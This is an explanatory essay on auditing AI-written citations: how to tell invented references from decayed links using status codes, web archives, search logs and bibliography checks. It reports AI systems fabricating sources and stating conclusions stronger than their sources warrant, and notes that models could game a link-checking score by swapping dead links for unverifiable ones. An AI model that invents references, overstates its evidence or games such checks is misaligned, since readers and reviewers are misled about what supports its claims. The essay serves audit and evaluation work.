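# Telling fabricated references from decayed ones when auditing AI citations

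## What can go wrong with a reference

A reference lets readers find the source of a claim and check it. On the web, it usually includes an address. A dead link is a web address that returns an error or no answer when someone tests it. Before language models wrote reports, readers took a dead link to mean that the page had once existed and was now gone. A dead link can now also mean that a language model made up the reference, complete with author, title and address, for a source that nobody ever published.

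Suppose a deep research agent (an AI system that searches and reads in many steps, then writes a long report with citations) produces twenty pages on urban flooding. One sentence gives the cost of a flood barrier and links to a page on a city council's website. An auditor follows the link and gets "Page not found". The council may have published the page in 2019 and dropped it when it rebuilt the site. The reference is then decayed, meaning that the source existed at the cited address but is no longer available there. Or the council may never have published such a page, in which case the reference is fabricated, whoever or whatever invented it. The auditor would see the same error message in both cases.

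### The work and its address

The council's page probably existed at only one address, so when that address fails, most of the evidence for the page is lost with it. For a journal article, the publisher, several indexes, many libraries and the reference lists of later articles all hold some record. Library catalogues do the same for a book, and court records and law reports for a reported decision. A link to any of these can stop working while the work itself remains easy to find. How much an auditor can infer about a work from a dead link therefore depends on the kind of work.

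Scholarly publishers use the DOI, a registered identifier that is meant to keep working when a work's web address changes. When an article moves, the publisher updates the address on record and the DOI stays the same. Ordinary web pages have no such identifier, but a web archive may hold a snapshot, which is a dated copy of the page. The best-known archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive. Its software visits and saves pages across the web, though it misses many.

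Fabrication and decay are also not the only things that can go wrong.

| State of the source | What the reader finds at the link | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Never existed | Usually an error | Fabricated reference |
| Existed and is gone | Usually an error | Decayed reference |
| Moved | An error, unless the old address forwards to the new one | Decayed reference, if nothing forwards |
| Changed since the citation | A working page without the cited content | Content drift |
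| Exists, but the citation has wrong details | An error if the mistake is in the address; otherwise the right page under a wrong name or date | Citation error |
| Exists, but does not support the claim | A working page that never contained the claim | Unsupported claim |

Four of the six states can end in the same error page. One wrong character in a real page's address is enough to produce it. Mozilla's *404 Not Found*, a reference page for web developers, lists mistyped addresses among the common causes of that error, along with pages that a site moved or deleted without forwarding visitors. When addresses stop leading to their pages over time, this is usually called link rot. Together with content drift, it makes up reference rot, the speed of which varies a great deal with the kind of source.

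Link tests can't detect the last state in the table, and it is common. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) scored the main conclusions of reports from seven research systems against the documents the reports cited. For every system and every question set, at least 22% of the conclusions were materially stronger than those documents warranted. An unsupported claim can also look exactly like content drift, since in both cases the page opens and the claim is missing. Only a snapshot from around the time of the citation would tell them apart.

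### What a server's answer means

When a browser or link checker requests a page, the server replies with a three-digit status code. Code 200 means success. Code 301 means the page has moved permanently, and the reply normally includes the new address, which a browser then opens automatically.

An auditor can conclude very little from a 404, the code behind "Page not found." *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines most HTTP status codes, gives it two possible meanings: the server found no current version of the page, or it will not disclose that one exists. The code doesn't show whether the absence is temporary or permanent, and it covers both pages that were removed and pages that never existed. The Queensland Government's *HTTP status references*, guidance for public websites, assigns 404 to pages under review, restricted pages whose existence visitors are not supposed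 to learn of, addresses with nothing at them, and addresses where it is uncertain whether anything ever existed.

Code 410, "Gone", would help more, because it implies that something was once there. But Fielding leaves its use to the site's owner, and most sites never set it up. Even a 410 doesn't quite prove decay, since a site that retires a whole section may send the code for every address under it, including invented ones.

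A server returns code 403 when it understands a request but refuses to fulfil it, and code 429 when it refuses because one visitor has sent too many requests in a given time. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, call the second case rate limiting. Anyone who tests links in bulk will see both codes, because many academic publishers block automated visitors and a program that tests thousands of addresses soon exceeds a site's limits.

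Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how misleading such replies are. They sampled 600 addresses that three AI systems had cited and that had returned neither 200 nor 404 to a simple checker. They then reopened each one in an automated browser that loads pages much as a person's browser does. Of the 110 addresses that had returned 429, most of them on the discussion site Reddit, 99.1% now opened normally. They counted 99.7% of the 383 addresses that had returned 403 as "not dead".

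Only 15.9% of the addresses that had returned a 403 showed any real content on the second try. Another 83.8% still showed a paywall or a robot check, which establishes that the site works but not that the particular page exists, because a site can block a robot before looking up the page. A 403 or a 429 therefore doesn't show whether a reference is real, and an auditor should record it as "not checked". An auditor should record "not found" only if every search ran to completion and none produced a match.

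A timeout is harder to interpret, because no code arrives. (Code 408 also signals a timeout, but it comes from a working server that waited too long for the rest of the request.) The host may have disappeared, but Google's guidance for website owners also attributes timeouts to overloaded networks and overly broad firewall rules. Nottingham and Fielding add that a busy server may drop connections instead of sending a 429, so a timeout can also mean that a working server refused the request. Rao and colleagues found that 47.7% of 65 addresses with connection errors were dead and the rest were either live or blocked.

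A link checker can also record a missing page as a working link, because some servers send an error page with code 200, which signals success. Such a page is called a soft 404, and a person sees at once that the content is missing. Google lists some innocent causes, such as a broken connection to the site's database or an internal search that returned nothing. Some sites also forward every unknown address to their home page, so a fabricated reference to such a site passes the automated test, and only someone who looks at the page will notice.

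### How a language model comes to write a reference

A language model produces a reference as it does any other text, by predicting what comes next. The information available to the model is what matters for an auditor.

Without a search tool, a model can draw only on what it retained from training. In *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, without web access. They gave it a question, asked which Wikipedia addresses would have the answer, and then tried to fetch each address. More than 68% were valid, even when they asked for ten at a time. Some of the others were malformed, and some pointed to Wikipedia pages that do not exist. Wikipedia is an easy case because an article's address contains its title, so a model that knows the subject can build the address by rule. The same rule can also produce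 a well-formed address for an article that does not exist.

Models also mix up papers when recalling them from memory. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of references that models wrote from memory, describes interference between papers on similar subjects. This interference is one plausible origin of the chimeric reference, which combines parts of real publications into one that does not exist.

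A search-augmented model, which can search the web before it answers, can copy an address from a search result. Copying leaves little room for invention, but it does not guarantee a working link. Rao and colleagues took the addresses for one of their two datasets from the search tools' result fields, not from the models' prose, and 8.2% of the 168,021 addresses still failed. A search index that lists pages after their removal would explain these failures better than invention by the model would.

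A copied address also doesn't mean that the model read the page. Singha Roy and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6, working with a web search tool, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. For the rest, it presumably relied on what the search results showed. This is a reason to doubt the claims in a report, but not a sign of fabrication, because the address of an unopened page can still have come from a search.

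In a long task, the address can also get separated from the material it belongs to. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) traced the material agents gathered into their first saved drafts, over 54 runs. Every item the agents collected carried an address, but only 6 of 11,241 units of draft text did. Any address in the finished report then has to be added back later, either from the saved results or from the model's own guess. The count does not show which. Rao and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes blend patterns from several retrieved pages into a plausible address that belongs to none of them, but they could not test this hypothesis without access to the systems' internal workings.

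*Wayfinder* (2026), a system that learns from an agent's citations which resources to search, filters out hallucinated documents by keeping a cited document only if one of the agent's searches returned it. An auditor who has the agent's search log can apply the same rule, but the finished report alone is not enough.

The rule would also discard some references to real pages, which points to a case that fits neither explanation for the council's dead link. Suppose the flood page was online in 2021 and other sites linked to it, so its address entered a model's training data. The council took the page down in 2023, and in 2026 the model writes the address from memory without opening anything. The reference is decayed by definition, because the source did exist at that address. But the usual defence of a decayed reference is that the writer consulted the page while it was still online, and here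 the model never did. The experiment by Ziems and colleagues makes it credible that a model could recall the address, as GPT-3 wrote thousands of real addresses without a search. It is hard to say how often current systems do this, because the final text doesn't show whether an address was written from memory.

A system that cites web addresses from memory would also produce dead links that often have archived copies. This weakens the inference Rao and colleagues draw from such links, that the system searched the web using a partly outdated index.

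### Two ways for an auditor to be wrong

An auditor who finds the council's link dead can mistake a real source for an invented one. Whoever signed the report then faces a charge of fabrication, perhaps with no way to disprove it. Such a charge is serious. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Rao and colleagues cite, a court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. The council's staff, who did publish the figure, also lose credit for it, and readers discard sound evidence.

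The auditor can also mistake an invented source for a lost one. Nobody complains about this error, the sentence about the flood barrier stays in the report, and a reader may plan a budget around an unsupported number. Later writers may copy the reference, and each copy makes the source seem more likely to exist.

Any rule for sorting dead links trades one of these errors against the other. Requiring stronger evidence before calling a reference fabricated means fewer real sources are wrongly accused, but more fabricated ones pass as decayed. The right balance probably depends on how the verdict will be used. An editor deciding whether to keep a sentence can ask for a better source without settling whether the original was fabricated, but a disciplinary panel can't leave that question open.

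## The view that a dead link with no archived copy was probably invented

The archive test is the simplest rule for sorting dead links. When a link fails, the auditor looks up its address in a web archive. If the archive holds a snapshot, the auditor records the reference as decayed, and if not, as probably fabricated. For the council's flood page, the auditor would paste the dead address into the Wayback Machine, which takes a few seconds.

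An archived snapshot is good evidence that a page once existed, because archives can only save pages that exist. A missing snapshot is weaker evidence that the page never existed, because archives also miss real pages. The lower an archive's coverage, meaning the share of real pages it has saved, the weaker this evidence is.

### The case for the test

Rao and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They label a dead link "hallucinated" if the Wayback Machine has no snapshot of it from any date, because they see "no historical evidence the URL ever existed". If a snapshot exists, they label the link "stale".

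The test is appealing partly because it takes few resources to run. Rao and colleagues' program for it has 83 lines of code and needs only web requests and archive lookups, with no language model to judge the results. Anyone with the list of addresses can rerun it and compare the answers. The auditor also doesn't need the source's text, which helps with scholarly work behind paywalls. They mention MisCiteBench, a collection of wrong citations on which automated checking was nearly perfect when the cited paper was open to read, but only 66–80% accurate when it was behind a paywall.

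They also argue that checking whether a source exists comes before checking whether it supports the claim. Most citation checkers compare a claim with the text of the cited page, so they have nothing to compare the claim with if the page never existed.

Their most practical argument is that invention and decay need different repairs. If a system invents addresses, its developer should tie citations more closely to the pages the system retrieved. If its links have decayed, the developer needs a fresher search index or a link check before the report goes out. In their data, OpenAI's Deep Research and GPT-4o with search had similar shares of dead links, 10.1% and 8.8%. About two-thirds of Deep Research's dead links had archived copies, and none of GPT-4o's did. A developer who saw only the dead-link rates would have no reason to treat the two systems differently.

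Wu and colleagues (2025) used the test before Rao and colleagues did, in SourceCheckup, a system for checking medical citations described in *Nature Communications*. Rao and colleagues report that models without web access gave valid addresses only 40–70% of the time in that study. Wu and colleagues looked up the invalid addresses in the Wayback Machine, found few of them there, and took this as evidence that the "invalid links were indeed hallucinated". That conclusion is easier to accept here than in most audits, because these models had no search results to copy from and ordinary decay is unlikely to explain a failure rate of 30–60%.

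### What the largest survey found

Rao and colleagues applied the test on a much larger scale. They report 53,090 addresses from DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English with the reports that 23 AI systems wrote in reply. Another 168,021 came from three models' answers to ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions that specialists in 32 fields wrote. The DRBench results by system cover only ten systems, with 23,269 addresses in total.

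For each address, a program first asked the server for a status code without the page itself, and requested the full page if the server refused. It counted an error code, a failed connection or a timeout as a dead link, with an exception for code 403. It then looked up every dead link in the Wayback Machine. These are the DRBench results, from the lowest share of dead links without a snapshot to the highest:

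| System | Links | Dead | Dead, no snapshot | Dead, with snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
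| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent addresses more often than search-augmented models, but their evidence reflects one poor performer and doesn't show much about deep research agents in general. Across the two agents, 10.7% of links were dead and had no archived snapshot, against 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models. Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links and had by far the worst rate in the table. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than six of the eight search-augmented models.

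In the ExpertQA results, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Differences between fields were larger within single models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had 4.0% dead links in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear more often because clinical guidelines change. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 had only 7.1% dead links on the same medical questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5.3%. The links came from search tools' results, so the models' search indexes may have differed in age. Rao and colleagues don't separate ExpertQA's dead links by whether they have archived snapshots, so the field differences cover all dead links, and the headline range of 3–13% "hallucinated" links comes from DRBench alone.

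Small counting decisions can also change these rates substantially. Reddit links, which tend to return a 429 error in bulk checks, made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations on ExpertQA. Rao and colleagues opened a few by hand, found they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Leaving Reddit out would raise the rate to 10.4%, and counting every Reddit link as dead would raise it to 26.7%.

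A similar problem may affect the DRBench table. Rao and colleagues write that the program counted 429s and timeouts as dead links, though both can come from working sites. A working page that failed to load for either reason and had no snapshot would have gone into the table as "hallucinated". Rao and colleagues don't report how many such cases there were.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited the citations that AI agents gave when answering open questions in biomedicine. Its first pass counted lookups that failed because of rate limits as missing records, which overstated fabrication by more than a factor of ten.

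### The urlhealth tool

Rao and colleagues released the test as a free program called urlhealth, which is more cautious than the method behind their table. It checks the archive only when an address returns a 404, then labels the address "dead" if there is a snapshot and "likely hallucinated" if there isn't. It labels an address that returns 200 "live" and everything else "unknown".

This caution produces a large "unknown" group. In one run on ExpertQA addresses, the group contained 5,898 of 29,384, or 20.1%. The 600 addresses in the browser re-test were sampled from this group. Rao and colleagues report that 89.0% of the sample were "not dead", but this includes both the 32.0% that showed real content and the 57.0% that were still blocked. The re-test did not settle the status of the blocked addresses.

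Rao and colleagues then tried urlhealth as a repair tool. Three models answered 435 ExpertQA questions and could call it to check their citations, replace bad ones and check again. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a preliminary run, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live.

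The trial's starting rates don't match the main survey, where GPT-5.1 had 8.5% dead links and Claude had 9.4%, because the trial used a sample of the questions and a different counting rule. The improvement for the three larger models is big enough that the exact starting point hardly matters. But "unknown" addresses don't count as dead, and they made up 20.2% of the addresses that Claude proposed, 19.7% of GPT-5.1's and 10.3% of Gemini's. A model can therefore improve its score by swapping a 404 for a page on a site that blocks robots. The trial also measured only whether links worked, so a model could replace a relevant source that had gone offline with a less relevant one that was still up.

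We can learn little about the archive test from the trial, because a model that removes every 404 gets the same result whether or not it has information about which pages had snapshots. This weakens the argument from different repairs, at least for someone cleaning up a report before publication. The distinction between fabricated and decayed links matters more to a developer who wants to know why a system produces dead links, or to anyone judging the conduct of the person who signed the report.

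### Four models with no archived dead links

Rao and colleagues base their boldest conclusion on the four table rows in which no dead link had a snapshot. They write that these OpenAI models "fabricate every non-resolving URL", meaning that the models made up every dead link they cited.

Multiplying the percentages by the number of links gives about 18 dead links for GPT-4.1, 22 for GPT-4.1 mini, 34 for GPT-4o and 35 for GPT-4o mini, which is too few to support "every" for any single model. Even if 15% of GPT-4.1's dead links overall had snapshots, a sample of 18 would contain none about one time in twenty.

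The four OpenAI models produced about 109 dead links in total, and none had an archived snapshot. By comparison, about 61% of the dead links from the two Claude models had snapshots, as did roughly 15–19% of those from the two Gemini models with search. The difference is hard to put down to chance, so something probably sets the OpenAI models apart. One possible explanation is that the models invented the links, but Rao and colleagues could not confirm this.

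A fault in the lookup could also explain the pattern in the table. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide for editors, reports that ChatGPT may add a tracking tag, such as "utm_source=openai", to the addresses it cites. If these four models did the same, the program may have searched the archive for the tagged address and missed a snapshot filed under the plain one. Rao and colleagues mention no step that removes such tags. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by stripping any tags from the 109 addresses and looking them up again.

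The method may also go wrong for whole systems at a time. Rao and colleagues dropped three systems from the analysis because all their links were classified as hallucinated, while the data on whether those links worked was undefined. They took this as a sign that the systems had not searched the web. I think it is at least as likely that a check failed to run, and such links belong under "not checked".

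### What search logs add

Rao and colleagues take the opposite pattern, in which many dead links have archived snapshots, as a sign that the system actually searched. They couldn't test this for the DRBench systems because they had no record of what the search tool returned.

For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the search results. The logs let them separate cited addresses that a search had returned from those the model had apparently written from memory.

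They sorted the addresses into four groups. An address that opened was valid. One that returned a 404 or 410 was dead if it had a snapshot and hallucinated if it had none. Timeouts, blocked pages and server errors went into an unknown group. They are more careful about the label than Rao and colleagues, and write that readers should take it to mean "likely, rather than definitively, hallucinated". (Both teams also call their counts lower bounds, which is open to dispute because gaps in the archive push the counts up.)

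The hallucinated group made up 2.0% or less of the cited addresses that came from searches on every platform. But a search tool had returned 3,387 of the 3,482 addresses in that group (97%). If the logs list only what the tool found, the model can't have invented those addresses. They are more likely to be real pages that disappeared without a snapshot, or faulty addresses in the search index. Some of the ChatGPT conversations date back to 2023, so pages cited in them had time to disappear.

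Most citations come from searches, so most errors of any kind will too, which makes rates more informative than counts. If the label identified invented links, it should be more common among addresses written from memory than among those from searches. On ChatGPT it was about half as common, at 0.97% against 2.00%. On Claude it was more common, at 3.09% against 1.11%, but the 3.09% represents only eight links.

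The same data count against the idea that a dead link with a snapshot probably came from a real search. Among ChatGPT's dead links, 45% of those from searches and 44% of those from memory had snapshots. For Claude, the figures were 56% and 68%, though again few of the links came from memory. An auditor could not have told from these shares which addresses came from a search. Amani and colleagues warn that they could only approximately identify which addresses came from memory, so some links may be in the wrong group, but this is still the most direct evidence available on the question.

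### Wikipedia's version

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing also uses the archive test, but only for a new article or draft with several broken links among its citations. It calls these links a strong sign that AI wrote the page, particularly if they are missing from archives such as the Internet Archive. It says most links break eventually, but that these circumstances make it "unlikely that the link was ever real".

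The conditions make the test much stronger. Anyone who consulted the sources for a new article probably did so recently, so the links have had little time to die. Requiring several broken links guards against bad luck with any one of them. If a third of real dead pages have no snapshot, a single dead link without one is unremarkable, but four out of four would occur by chance only about once in eighty cases. That calculation assumes the pages are independent, and it fails if all four were on one badly archived site that has since closed.

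The guide also lists innocent explanations for a broken link. Some links work only for people with university library access. Automated scripts damage others, and a link missing its beginning or end suggests that a person copied it carelessly.

Other people's descriptions of the guide can omit these conditions. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* keeps the point about the Internet Archive. The A.V. Club's *Read this*, which summarises an article in The Verge, lists dead links as an example of "non-existent references" without these conditions. An editor following that version would treat every decayed reference as fabricated.

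### Newer systems

The systems in Rao and colleagues' survey date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones produce fewer broken links. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required web searches. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94.1% to 100% of the links worked. GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks. Two of the three open models did worse, with 80.8% of links working for Llama 4 Maverick and 83.9% for OSS-120B.

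Onweller and colleagues counted paywalls, blocked pages and timeouts as failures, so the true share of dead links was probably lower still. They didn't check any archives, so their figures don't show how many of the failed links were invented. The comparison with the earlier survey is also rough because Rao and colleagues tested DRBench reports that another team had collected in 2025, which gave the links more time to go dead.

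If newer systems do invent fewer addresses, a missing snapshot is weaker evidence of fabrication, because real pages that disappeared without being archived will make up a larger share of the dead links with no snapshot. A missing snapshot was stronger evidence of fabrication for the models in SourceCheckup, which had no web access, than it is for a current model that copies addresses from search results.

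The more common problem is a working link to a source that doesn't support the claim. In Onweller and colleagues' study, the cited page supported the claim in only 39–77% of cases across the 11 commercial models. When they let GPT-5.4 search more by raising its limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while at least 97% of its links kept working. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, a nonprofit that works with students who edit Wikipedia, reports that 7% of the articles it had identified as AI-written had fake sources, but more than two-thirds contained claims that the cited source didn't support.

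Jeong's audit shows most clearly how much the two problems can differ. It covered 4,863 citations from three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which could search ten biomedical databases. The citations were identifiers, such as PubMed article numbers and clinical trial registration numbers, so the results don't apply directly to ordinary web addresses. Only about 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, did not exist. The rate was much higher for GLM-5.1, at about 15%, and most of its nonexistent identifiers were trial numbers.

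An AI model judged that 15.9% of the identifiers that did exist led to a paper that did not support the claim, while a second model put the figure at 10.6%. A small check by non-specialists flagged fewer cases, so the true rate is uncertain. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a Covid-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but the PubMed number it cited belonged to a study of eye disease.

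That example also shows why 0.7% may understate how often the models made something up. PubMed assigns its numbers roughly in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper. An invented number will usually lead to a real article, which an auditor who starts from dead links won't check.

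## The view that a failed search proves nothing by itself

Under the archive test, a failed lookup counts against the source. The opposing view is that a lookup can fail for many other reasons. The checking program may have misread the reference, the index may not include the work, the service may have refused the query, or the writer may have mistyped a digit. On this view, a failed lookup is a reason to look further, and an auditor should call a reference "fabricated" only after every search has completed and a person has read the entry.

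The best evidence for this view comes from an audit whose author withdrew the main result. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) covers the reference lists of 50 survey papers on large language models. In version 1, from January, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations led to no digital object, and took this as a sign of widespread AI fabrication.

A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures, in which İlter had attributed 78.5% to parsing, meaning the program could not interpret the extracted text, and only 5.1% to pure hallucination. İlter re-examined the program and its data, read the same 50 bibliographies again from the authors' source files, and replaced the paper in November. The new count was 13 fabricated references among 9,012 checkable ones, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08–0.25%).

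### How the first audit went wrong

The first program took its references from PDF files. It found DOIs by looking for "10.", four to nine digits, a slash, and then any run of letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, including dots, colons and slashes. In ordinary text, the space after a DOI ends the run. But software that extracts text from a PDF can lose the spaces between words, so the match can continue into the next word.

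One reference contained the DOI 10.1145/3544548.3581340, followed by the label "URL" and a web address. The space after the DOI had disappeared, so the program captured all three as a single identifier. Nobody had registered that identifier, so the lookup failed and the program recorded it as hallucinated, although the first 23 characters were a valid DOI.

The program put 154 citations in this "broken link" group. İlter later found extra text attached to 116 of them. Another 33 were fragments, such as 10.48550/ar, and the remaining five looked like complete DOIs. Their records nevertheless carried the note "confirmed hallucination".

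The program also found no citations in 16 of the 50 papers. Version 1 presented its results as covering all 50, but the 5,514 citations came from the other 34. The 16 unread papers had 3,079 references, a third of the total, and contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

Two further errors affected the interpretation more than the 17.0% itself. İlter could not reproduce the figures for individual papers from the archived data. The highest, 58.8%, predated a step that reclassified some citations, and the statistics had included the 16 unread papers with a rate of zero. Version 1 also gave the study period as 16 months, but the papers spanned about four and a half months. İlter had interpreted a flat trend over the supposed 16 months as a stable "equilibrium of decay".

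Version 1 presented 17.0% as a minimum, on the grounds that some of the 1,780 citations in its "unknown" group were probably phantoms too. The second audit confirmed that 1,172 of those 1,780 were real.

### What the "phantoms" were

İlter checked the first program's 939 "phantoms" by comparing the text of each citation with the source bibliographies, ignoring spaces and punctuation. Of these, 731 matched a reference. The new program automatically confirmed 652 of the 731 as the cited work. Another 42 were real works with a faulty identifier, web pages and similar material, or references that the program could not check. İlter reviewed the last 37 by hand and judged none of them fabricated.

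The other 208 matched nothing. İlter thinks they were pieces of tables, captions and broken lines that the program wrongly labeled as citations. That is plausible but harder to confirm, since there is no reference to compare them with.

None of the 5,514 citations, whatever their label, matched any of the 13 fabricated references, even though four of the 13 were in a paper that the first program had read. The program had also flagged hundreds of real works.

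### The second audit, step by step

For version 2, İlter read the bibliographies from LaTeX files, the typesetting source that authors upload with their papers. This avoids most of the damage that PDF extraction causes. The 9,281 references then went through this sequence:

1. If a reference had a DOI, the program looked it up in the DOI system. If the DOI existed, the program compared its registered title with the cited title.
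2. If a reference had an identifier from the preprint site arXiv, the program compared the cited title with the preprint's latest title and its first one, because authors sometimes rename papers.
3. If neither identifier confirmed the work, the program searched Crossref, a register of works with DOIs, and OpenAlex, an open index that also covers works without them.
4. The program sorted the references it had not confirmed, keeping those "not found" apart from those "not checked" because a lookup had failed to run. Web pages, software and datasets went into a separate group.
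5. For partial matches, references not found and references whose identifier belonged to another work, the program searched again by title. It then compared the surnames of the first three authors on the best record with the cited authors.
6. İlter gave each of these references a verdict by hand.

The program scored the similarity of two titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, relative to their length. For two titles of 80 characters, eight changes would give a similarity of about 90%. A score of at least 85% counted as a match, and 50–85% as a partial match. Two different papers can have titles that differ by only one word and still score high, so İlter also required every substantive word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

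The program confirmed 8,645 references, or 93.1%. Another 41 were real works with a faulty identifier, 261 were web pages and similar material, and eight were marked "not checked". That left 326 for the last two steps: 277 partial matches, 37 not found and 12 with another work's identifier. İlter classified 189 of them as real works, 19 as real works missing from the indexes, and 18 as real works with damaged entries. Another 79 were blog posts, theses and similar items that the program had not recognised. Four had altered details, four remained unresolved, and 13 were fabricated.

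In these results, the program had marked 49 references as "not found" or as carrying another work's identifier, and only five of them were fabricated. That is about 10%, some 70 times the rate in the whole corpus, so a failed search is worth following up. But an auditor who called all 49 fabricated would have been wrong about nine times out of ten. The auditor would also have missed the other eight fabrications, which the program had marked as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

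The 0.14% figure also has weaknesses. İlter prepared the verdicts with the help of an AI assistant, Claude, and no second person independently checked them. İlter searched individually for only 46 of the 326 references and judged the other 280 from the record the program had found, the entry itself and knowledge of the literature. One index, DBLP, blocked automated queries, and the arXiv title search stopped partway through. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats references as independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers. Another sample of 50 papers could easily have contained zero or four such papers.

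More seriously, the first three steps accept a reference on its title without checking its authors, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would have passed as confirmed. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, 17 of the 30 hallucinated references combined a real title with false details, and all 17 had at least some invented author names. If İlter's corpus had the same mix, the true count would be nearer 30 than 13, though the rate would still be only about 0.3%.

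### Why single checks miss chimeric references

Nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric. One is a supposed 2022 article in the journal *Patterns*, "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases", credited to Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen. İlter found no such paper. The entry resembles a 2022 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article on human-like biases in language models, whose first three authors are Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen. The entry's DOI also has the right prefix for *Patterns*, so the citation looks fine at a glance.

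A title search may not lead to the real paper, as happened with five of the nine. If it does, the two titles may be so similar that the difference looks like a slip.

Comparing authors helps only once a search has found the real paper. In the example above, the first three surnames match, so İlter's comparison would have found nothing wrong with them. The comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, and only four of the 67 references it flagged were fabricated.

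An identifier can mislead an auditor about whether a reference is real. Two of the nine carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Following the identifier would lead to a real paper on the right subject. But of the 41 real works with identifier errors, 30 carried an identifier that belongs to a different work. In two more cases the writer was not at fault, because the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, displays unregistered codes beginning 10.5555 as DOIs, and these never resolve.

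İlter had to read the entries to find most of the fabrications. The same two invented co-authors appeared on two different references, which a program that checks one reference at a time can't detect. One entry had an author called "The AI Guy", and another paper credited real systems to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and "Johnson, Peter; Davis, Emily".

People can disagree about what to call the same entry. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, includes a set of 519 "hallucinated" entries, of which 139 point to works that a reader can find despite a wrong description. It also compares the rules of two machine learning conferences. ICML 2026 counts a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. The organisers of ICLR 2026 also counted references that gave "egregiously incorrect" details for real documents. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich,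 Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) use a definition between these two, counting nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists but not differences in venue or year.

These definitions matter when someone publishes a list of offenders. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues named 50 submissions with a "confirmed" case each. One cites a real paper, "Segment everything everywhere all at once", with entirely wrong authors, which would count under ICLR's description but not under ICML's rule. Another cites a paper on the software MLflow. They comment that the authors and conference match a real paper, but that the title is "somewhat different" and the year is wrong. Under İlter's scheme this would probably be a real work with altered details. The error may have been mere carelessness, but the submission is on a public list of hallucinations.

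### How often checkers flag real references

İlter's first program was unusually bad, but other checkers also flag many real works. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 by hand and found problems with the other 33, ranging from wrong titles to sources they could not verify.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
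|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the real references, and HalRef flagged three-quarters. Badalova and Mayr blame misread PDFs, formatting problems, gaps in the databases, limits on queries and difficult set-up. The test is small, and one document supplied 65 of the references, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. HalRef, for instance, is designed for papers in the layout of one conference series.

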